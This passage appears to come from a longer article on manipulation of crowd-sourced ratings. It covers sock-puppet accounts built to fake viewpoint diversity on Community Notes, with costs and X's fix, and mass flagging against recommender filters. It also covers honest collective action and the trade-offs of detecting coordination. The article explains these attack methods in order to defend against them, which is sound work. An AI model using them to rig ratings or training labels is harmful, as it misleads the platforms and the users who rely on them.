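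Organised groups have tried to use this veto. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked subscribers to rate a note on one of the owner's posts as unhelpful. The note reached "helpful" status about three hours after somebody proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests from this channel and another. They could not show that the request caused the note to lose its status, since notes also lose it through ordinary ratings.

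### Why apparent diversity can be false

Bridging infers a user's position from their past ratings, which the user chooses. One person who controls several accounts can therefore give them rating histories that place them in opposite camps. If these accounts later agree about a note, the formula treats this as agreement between people who normally disagree.

Selvam and colleagues estimated how much damage this could do, using real notes and ratings from X. For each note less than two weeks old, they calculated how many extra ratings would lift its score above 0.40. They ran all the tests as simulations and manipulated no notes on the live site.

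| Notes with a score below | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, narrow range of positions | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, wide range of positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.05 (threshold for "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold for "helpful") | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's figure of 10.7% assumes that the accounts can take any position that real users occupy. The team's 100 simulated accounts reached a narrower range of positions, for which the figure is 7.0%. In both cases, most of the notes at risk were already fairly close to the threshold. "Lower quality" here means a below-average score from the same formula, so the figures don't measure how many false or misleading notes somebody could promote.

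Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts. That estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires a note to have at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis. These checks would make repeated manipulation harder, though accounts built to look diverse would easily meet the four-rating requirement.

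They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If the existing raters are clustered on one side, a low rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line and raise its height at the centre. The strategyproof voting rules described earlier prevent this.

In response, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can no longer rely on accounts that seek out a particular note, because most of them will never be asked to rate it. If X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from $30 to $3,000. This estimate comes from the team's cost model, not from measuring how well the check works.

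Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. Their access let them fix the weakness before publishing it, but they also have an interest in showing that the fix works. X publishes the code and ratings, so outside researchers can check much of the analysis.

Developers who hire raters can get similar protection by assigning comparisons at random. If a group makes up 1% of the raters and three people judge each pair, only about one pair in 3,400 will have two or more judges from the group. The group still supplies 1% of the labels, but it can't concentrate them on the answers it cares about. Random assignment is harder when members of the public rate answers to their own questions.

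### What small groups did to recommender systems

Research on recommender systems gives some idea of how a small group can have a large effect even when every member's influence is limited. De Toni and colleagues studied a system that promises to keep the share of unwanted recommendations below a limit $\alpha$. It learns what people don't want from a "not interested" button, and sets one filtering threshold for everybody. If $K$ of the $Q$ users whose data set the threshold are attackers, and they flag an average share $r$ of their recommendations, the expected share of unwanted items for everyone else is at most

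$$\max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\,r\right).$$

Suppose the limit is 1%, and 1% of users flag half of what they see. Their reports use up half of the limit, so the system has to filter everyone else's recommendations much more strictly.

Each attacker adds the same small amount to this bound, but a group's effect on recommendation quality can be disproportionately large. On the video platform Kuaishou, which supplied the data, ordinary users flag about 0.002% of videos. If 1% of users flag 10% of what they see, they submit about 50 times as many reports as all other users combined.

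About 40 users, or 1% of those whose data determined the threshold, reduced a standard measure of recommendation quality for other users by up to 20%. The stricter filter removed so many videos that up to 80% of recommended videos were ones people had already seen. This attack required knowing the system's internal risk scores, which users can't normally see. When 0.2% of users flagged a tenth of their videos, quality fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and about 2% if they relied on the number of likes instead. The attackers also failed to suppress a chosen category of videos. Flagging only that category had about the same effect on its visibility as flagging videos at random.

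Giving each user a separate threshold solved most of the problem, because each person's reports then affected only their own recommendations. Learning a separate reward for each user, where a developer can do so, would give the same protection.

Ranking items by popularity can further amplify a group's activity. In *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), simulated accounts worked together to promote chosen items. When the system ranked items by popularity, those items' share of ordinary users' recommendations rose by 47 percentage points on music data and 14 on film data. When it picked items at random, the share hardly changed. With a more complex recommender, there was almost no effect until fake profiles exceeded 15% of the total, and the increase at 25% was about 3.5 points. These results show that ranking rules matter a great deal, but they don't predict what would happen on a particular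 site because the simulated users were not fitted to real behaviour.

### Honest people who organise

Honest groups can produce the same patterns as attackers. De Toni and colleagues point out that a few users who sincerely flag many videos could tighten the filter for everyone, as the attackers in their simulation did. Members of a patients' association might all mark the same medical answer as harmful on the same afternoon because they read the same newsletter. Their ratings would agree closely and arrive together, the same signs that software uses to detect coordination.

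Organising is also common among users of recommendation platforms. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some groups do this to support authors whose work they believe a platform suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues showed that such campaigns can improve recommendations. In their model, a system with limited information learns the majority's tastes but not a minority's, so it recommends popular items to everybody. If some majority users deliberately overrate a niche item, the system learns enough about the minority to serve it properly. The exaggeration has to be large enough for the system to detect, but not so large that it classifies these users as members of the minority. In a test on book ratings, the researchers simulated a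 campaign by 80% of the readers who preferred popular books. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed.

This is a difficult case for any test based on honesty, because the helpers misreported their own preferences. A strategyproof rule would remove their reason to do so, and a filter for false ratings would remove their labels. Either change would give the minority worse recommendations.

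Small honest groups can also have large effects. De Toni and colleagues describe an experiment from *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), in which fans made a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists, with control of as little as 0.01% of the training data. An attacker promoting a song for money could use the same method.

When each rater's influence is capped, an honest group needs as many members as a group of attackers to move a score. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in differentially private training. They simulated groups that tried to teach a classifier to associate a hidden signal with a chosen label. On image, text and banking data, groups needed more members to succeed when privacy was stricter. The researchers warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for weakening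 organised users, but they found no evidence that any company had done so.

Deleting ratings that look coordinated can leave an honest group with no influence, whereas a cap on each rater's influence still lets the group gain influence by recruiting more people. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 groups are manipulative, and a detector flags 90% of the manipulative groups and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 manipulative groups and 49 honest ones, so 73% of the flagged groups would be honest.

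Reducing the weight of similar raters is less drastic than deleting their ratings, but it still penalises communities for having a shared view. If a developer counted a cluster of $n$ similar raters as $\sqrt n$ people, 100 patients who agreed about a treatment would have ten votes between them, while 100 who disagreed with one another would keep all 100. *CoSimRec* cautions that its labels for coordinated behaviour don't imply that similar real accounts are automated or deceptive.

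Evidence that one person controls several accounts is a much better reason to remove votes than similarity between their ratings, because it doesn't depend on how the accounts rate. When the only evidence is that a group's ratings look alike, a developer can delay the decision and collect more judgements from randomly chosen raters. X does something similar when a note's score depends too heavily on its most active raters. If the new raters agree with the group, the developer can keep its ratings. If they disagree, the group may be manipulative, or it may know something that most people don't, as patients with a rare disease often do.
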